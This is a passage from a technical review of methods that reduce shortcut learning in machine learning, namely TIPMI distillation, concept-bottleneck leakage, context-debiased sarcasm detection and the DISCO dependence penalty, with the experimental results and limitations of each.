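Here n is the number of examples, A limits the size of the weights, and B₁ and B₂ limit the size of the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input. If B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4, the ordinary teacher needs about 2.8 times as many examples to reach the same bound. These are upper limits on complexity, so they don't prove that the actual errors differ by that much. The analysis also assumes that the training data contain no spurious correlation.

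#### Tests on birds, knees and reviews

The workshop version describes tests on three datasets, with shortcuts that the researchers planted.

| Dataset | Label | Mediator | Planted shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,155 bird images | Waterbird or landbird | The bird cut out on a black background | Water or land background, black squares |
| 4,982 knee X-rays | Osteoarthritis or not | 16 measurements of the joint gap | Black and white boxes |
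| 20,000 food reviews | At least four stars or fewer | The review's short summary | Altered words such as "thexxxxx" |

In one test, the researchers planted a feature that matched the label in every training example, then varied how often it matched in the test data and measured AUROC. On the bird and knee data, TIPMI did about as well as ordinary training when the test data resembled the training data, and better at every other level of association. Ordinary training is hard to match on test data that resembles the training data, because the planted feature alone would have given every answer. A rival method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group did no better than ordinary training, because the training data contained no examples that broke the pattern.

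The review test was designed to violate an assumption, because a summary leaves out some of what the star rating affects in the full review. TIPMI still did better than competing methods on most test distributions, but worse on those close to the training data. Cross-fitting helped considerably in the bird and review tests. It made no difference in the knee test, where the teacher was a small network and less likely to memorise the labels.

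The 2026 paper reports that TIPMI and mediator bottleneck models both outperformed several leading methods on one language and two vision datasets. Real mediators may be less clean than those in the workshop tests. For example, a specialist who already knows the diagnosis might measure a doubtful joint as narrower, and the teacher would then learn from a biased mediator.

### Whether the extra information explains the gain

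Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that there is little theoretical reason to expect privileged information to help. They examined two main ways of using it, one of which was generalised distillation, the family of teacher-student methods that includes TIPMI. Improvements that other researchers had credited to privileged information often came from anomalies in the datasets or changes to the model's design. In experiments across many fields, leading methods failed to transfer knowledge from the privileged information effectively.

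This casts the most doubt on the claim that TIPMI needs fewer examples. The robustness claim has a separate justification. The mediator changes the target that the student learns to predict, so it could help under distribution shift even if it didn't help on familiar data.

Still, the robustness could come from the loss function. The TIPMI student minimises squared error, while the ordinary models in the workshop tests minimised cross-entropy, and Puli and colleagues found that discouraging large margins can itself reduce shortcut use. Zapzalka and Makar also compare TIPMI with self-distillation, in which the teacher gets the same input as the student, which partly controls for the effects of distillation.

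A stricter control would shuffle the measurements among knees with the same diagnosis before the teacher produces the student's targets. The targets would have the same overall distribution but carry no information about a particular knee beyond its diagnosis. If a student trained on these targets were just as robust, the measurements could not be the reason for its robustness.

### How the bypass returns through a bottleneck

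A mediator bottleneck is meant to remove the direct path by giving the second network only the predicted mediator. But that prediction is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information about the input beyond the mediator itself. Researchers call this concept leakage, after concept bottleneck models, which predict human-understandable concepts as an intermediate step.

In the blurred X-ray example, the first network correctly combines the joint's appearance with the marker to estimate the probability that the joint is narrow. Each combination gives a different probability, so a flexible second network can recover from it whether the marker was present.

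| Joint looks | Marker | Predicted probability of a narrow joint | Probability of arthritis learned by the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Narrow | No | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Wide | Yes | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Wide | No | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The second network treats a 73% chance of a narrow joint as evidence against arthritis and a 27% chance as evidence for it. Its answers follow the marker, although it never receives the X-ray. Training the second network on the true joint widths would prevent most of this. If its predictions for narrow and wide joints were then weighted by the first network's probabilities, the results would be 0.78, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.22. Only the smaller effect from the TIPMI example would remain.

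Real networks leak information too. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concepts were useless and the accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. The predicted probability that a 3 is a 5 depends on the shape of the 3, so the predicted probabilities still contained information about the digits.

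Leakage can be stronger when the two networks train together and an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the task was to tell whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only two. Those two signs alone allow an AUROC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so it had passed information about the third number through the other two concepts. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not stop the leakage. A method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated also failed to stop it in a separate test on digits.

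#### Tests for leakage

One test compares the model with the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the surplus,

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

In the X-ray example, the model is 95% accurate on data like the training data, while predictions from the true joint width can reach only 80%, so the surplus Λ is 15 points. A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because mistakes in predicting the concepts can hide it.

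A second test rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 and retrains the second network. In the example, accuracy falls from 95% to 74% because rounding removes the information about the marker. Part of such a drop can be harmless, since rounding also discards the first network's legitimate uncertainty. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a good deal about the digits.

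They also tested purity by trying to predict each concept from the units assigned to the others. If the concepts are independent, the AUROC should be about 0.5. In the three-number experiment it was above 0.6 for the labelled concepts, even when the model had all three. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) measures both kinds of leakage with information theory. One score covers extra information about the label, and the other extra information about other concepts. The scores strongly predicted how models behaved when someone corrected their concepts by hand.

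None of these tests identifies what has leaked. If analysts suspect a particular shortcut, such as a marker on the X-ray, they can measure its direct effect by adding it to the same X-ray and running both networks again. They should let the first network predict the concepts each time, because fixing the concepts by hand would block the leak.

#### When leakage is useful

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls leakage an instance of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model whose second network was trained on the true concepts reached 47.61% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.31%.

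That second model had an extra loss term that measured its label errors when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. This encouraged it to keep using the concepts. For each species, its five most heavily weighted units included an average of 4.31 of the five concepts that the leak-free model weighted most. Two training runs of the leak-free model shared an average of 4.45 of their top five concepts. Without the extra term, the second model's overlap with the leak-free model was 2.01.

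A leaky model can still use its concepts much as a leak-free one does. But the 500 unlabelled units are also an open direct path, and the extra 26 points of accuracy could come from beak shape or from the typical background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Changing the backgrounds would help show how much of the gain depends on them.

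### Training against context

Many datasets have no recorded mediators. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) instead use large pretrained models to separate the meaning of a post from its context. Their main example is detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and an image. In the training data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs are associated with sarcasm. Their graph treats this spurious context as the mediator, so the natural direct effect is the signal to keep.

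To estimate that signal, they mask the meaningful words or image regions and run the model on what remains. If p is the model's prediction from the whole post, and pᵢ and pₜ are its predictions from the image context and text context alone, the corrected prediction is

p − αpᵢ − βpₜ.

This method ranks answers by the natural direct effect only under strong assumptions, for example, that meaning and context contribute additively. The researchers choose the values of α and β between 0 and 1 that work best on validation data.

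The method also builds the correction into training, by giving the model some contexts without the meaning and labelling them with the wrong answer. For example, the context of a sarcastic post, such as a mention of the weather, is labelled "not sarcastic". This may teach the model the opposite association instead of none, and an even split between the two labels would be a more neutral target. The method skips any context that predicts the right answer almost as well as the whole post does, though these are the cases where a shortcut is most likely.

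The full system has three fine-tuned copies of the model, called experts. All three train on ordinary posts, but the second also trains on relabelled image contexts and the third on relabelled text contexts. A separate classifier, called the router, chooses which experts to use for each post. The results below are for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024. Computing requirements are relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

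| | Training cost | Cost at use | Accuracy on sarcasm | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 86.74% | 69.79% |
| Subtraction at use | 1 | 3 | 87.68% | 71.46% |
| Training on relabelled contexts | About 1 | 1 | 88.13% | 70.79% |
| Experts and router | About 3 | About 3 | 88.42% | 72.08% |

Training on relabelled contexts achieved most of the full system's gain on sarcasm without adding computation when the model is used. These scores come from the standard test sets, where the usual associations may still hold, so they are weak evidence that the methods remove shortcuts.

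The router worked poorly. In one breakdown of 2,409 posts, 569 needed correction by the researchers' rule, but the router chose the right kind for only 57 of them. It made the right choice for 74.3% of all posts, whereas always choosing "no correction" would have been right for 76.4%. With an ideal router, accuracy on sarcasm rose to 92.40%. That figure, which Wu, Huang and Wu treat as the system's potential, is probably too optimistic. The ideal router's rule uses the correct answer for each post, so its choices can reveal part of that answer.

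### Penalising dependence on a known feature

If the misleading feature is on record, training can penalise the model for relying on it. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, do this for regression, where the label is a number rather than a category. In their graph, the label Y affects the image directly, and this path is the one to keep. The unwanted variables are of two kinds: mediators W between the label and the image, and variables Z that are linked to both without being an effect of the label. The prediction Ŷ should satisfy

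Ŷ ⊥ (W, Z) | Y,

which has the same form as Veitch and colleagues' condition for cases where the label causes the text. Kavak and colleagues prove that under their graph this condition removes the indirect and spurious effects, and keeps the direct effect constant across all observed values of W and Z.

The penalty is based on distances between pairs of images. Suppose the task is to estimate the angle of a face, and the unwanted variable is the direction of the light. Among faces at about the same angle, let a be the difference between two images' predictions and b the difference between their lighting directions. If a tends to be large when b is large, the predictions depend on the lighting. The method calculates

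S₁ + S₂ − 2S₃,

where S₁ is the average of a × b over pairs of images, and S₂ is the average of a times the average of b. S₃ is the average of a × b when the two differences share only one image. The result is zero, apart from sampling error, when lighting and predictions are independent at each angle. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this quantity, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

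S₃ involves three images at a time, so the amount of computation grows with the cube of the batch size, the number of images processed together. Using four times as many images takes 64 times as much computation, compared with 16 times for two rival penalties, HSCIC and CIRCE. But *DISCO* has only one setting to tune in its estimate of dependence, while each rival has three, so trying every combination of five values per setting would take 5 runs instead of 125.

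Kavak and colleagues trained models on data with a planted association and tested them on data without it. In one task, models estimated the pose of a face under changing light, using 16,128 photographs of 28 people. In another, they estimated the vertical position of a shape whose horizontal position was misleading. *DISCO*, HSCIC and CIRCE had similar errors on both tasks. In the third task, models estimated the rotation of a simulated three-dimensional object, with five unwanted mediators covering its position, brightness and size. *DISCO* did slightly better than HSCIC there, and CIRCE did poorly. Each comparison used only five training runs per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

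### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Extra information needed in training | Cost at use | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator bottleneck | Mediators | Two models | Suffers if the mediators are incomplete and nothing leaks | Outperformed several leading methods |
| TIPMI | Mediators | One model | Little or no loss on birds and knees, some on reviews | Better than ordinary training in most tests |
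| Experts and router | Automatic split of meaning and context | About three times the ordinary cost | Gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points | Main tests used standard data |
| *DISCO* | Unwanted variables | One model | Main tests used shifted data | Level with rivals on two tasks, slightly ahead on one |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing their results does not show which of the four methods is best. The choice depends mainly on what information is available. A hospital with joint measurements for its old X-rays could use TIPMI, even if nobody knew which features were misleading. If it had only a record of which images contained a marker, it could penalise dependence on the marker, provided that some images went against the usual association between marker and label. If it had neither kind of record but had data from several hospitals where the association differed, it could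 try Direct-Effect Risk Minimization, which infers the misleading feature from those differences.
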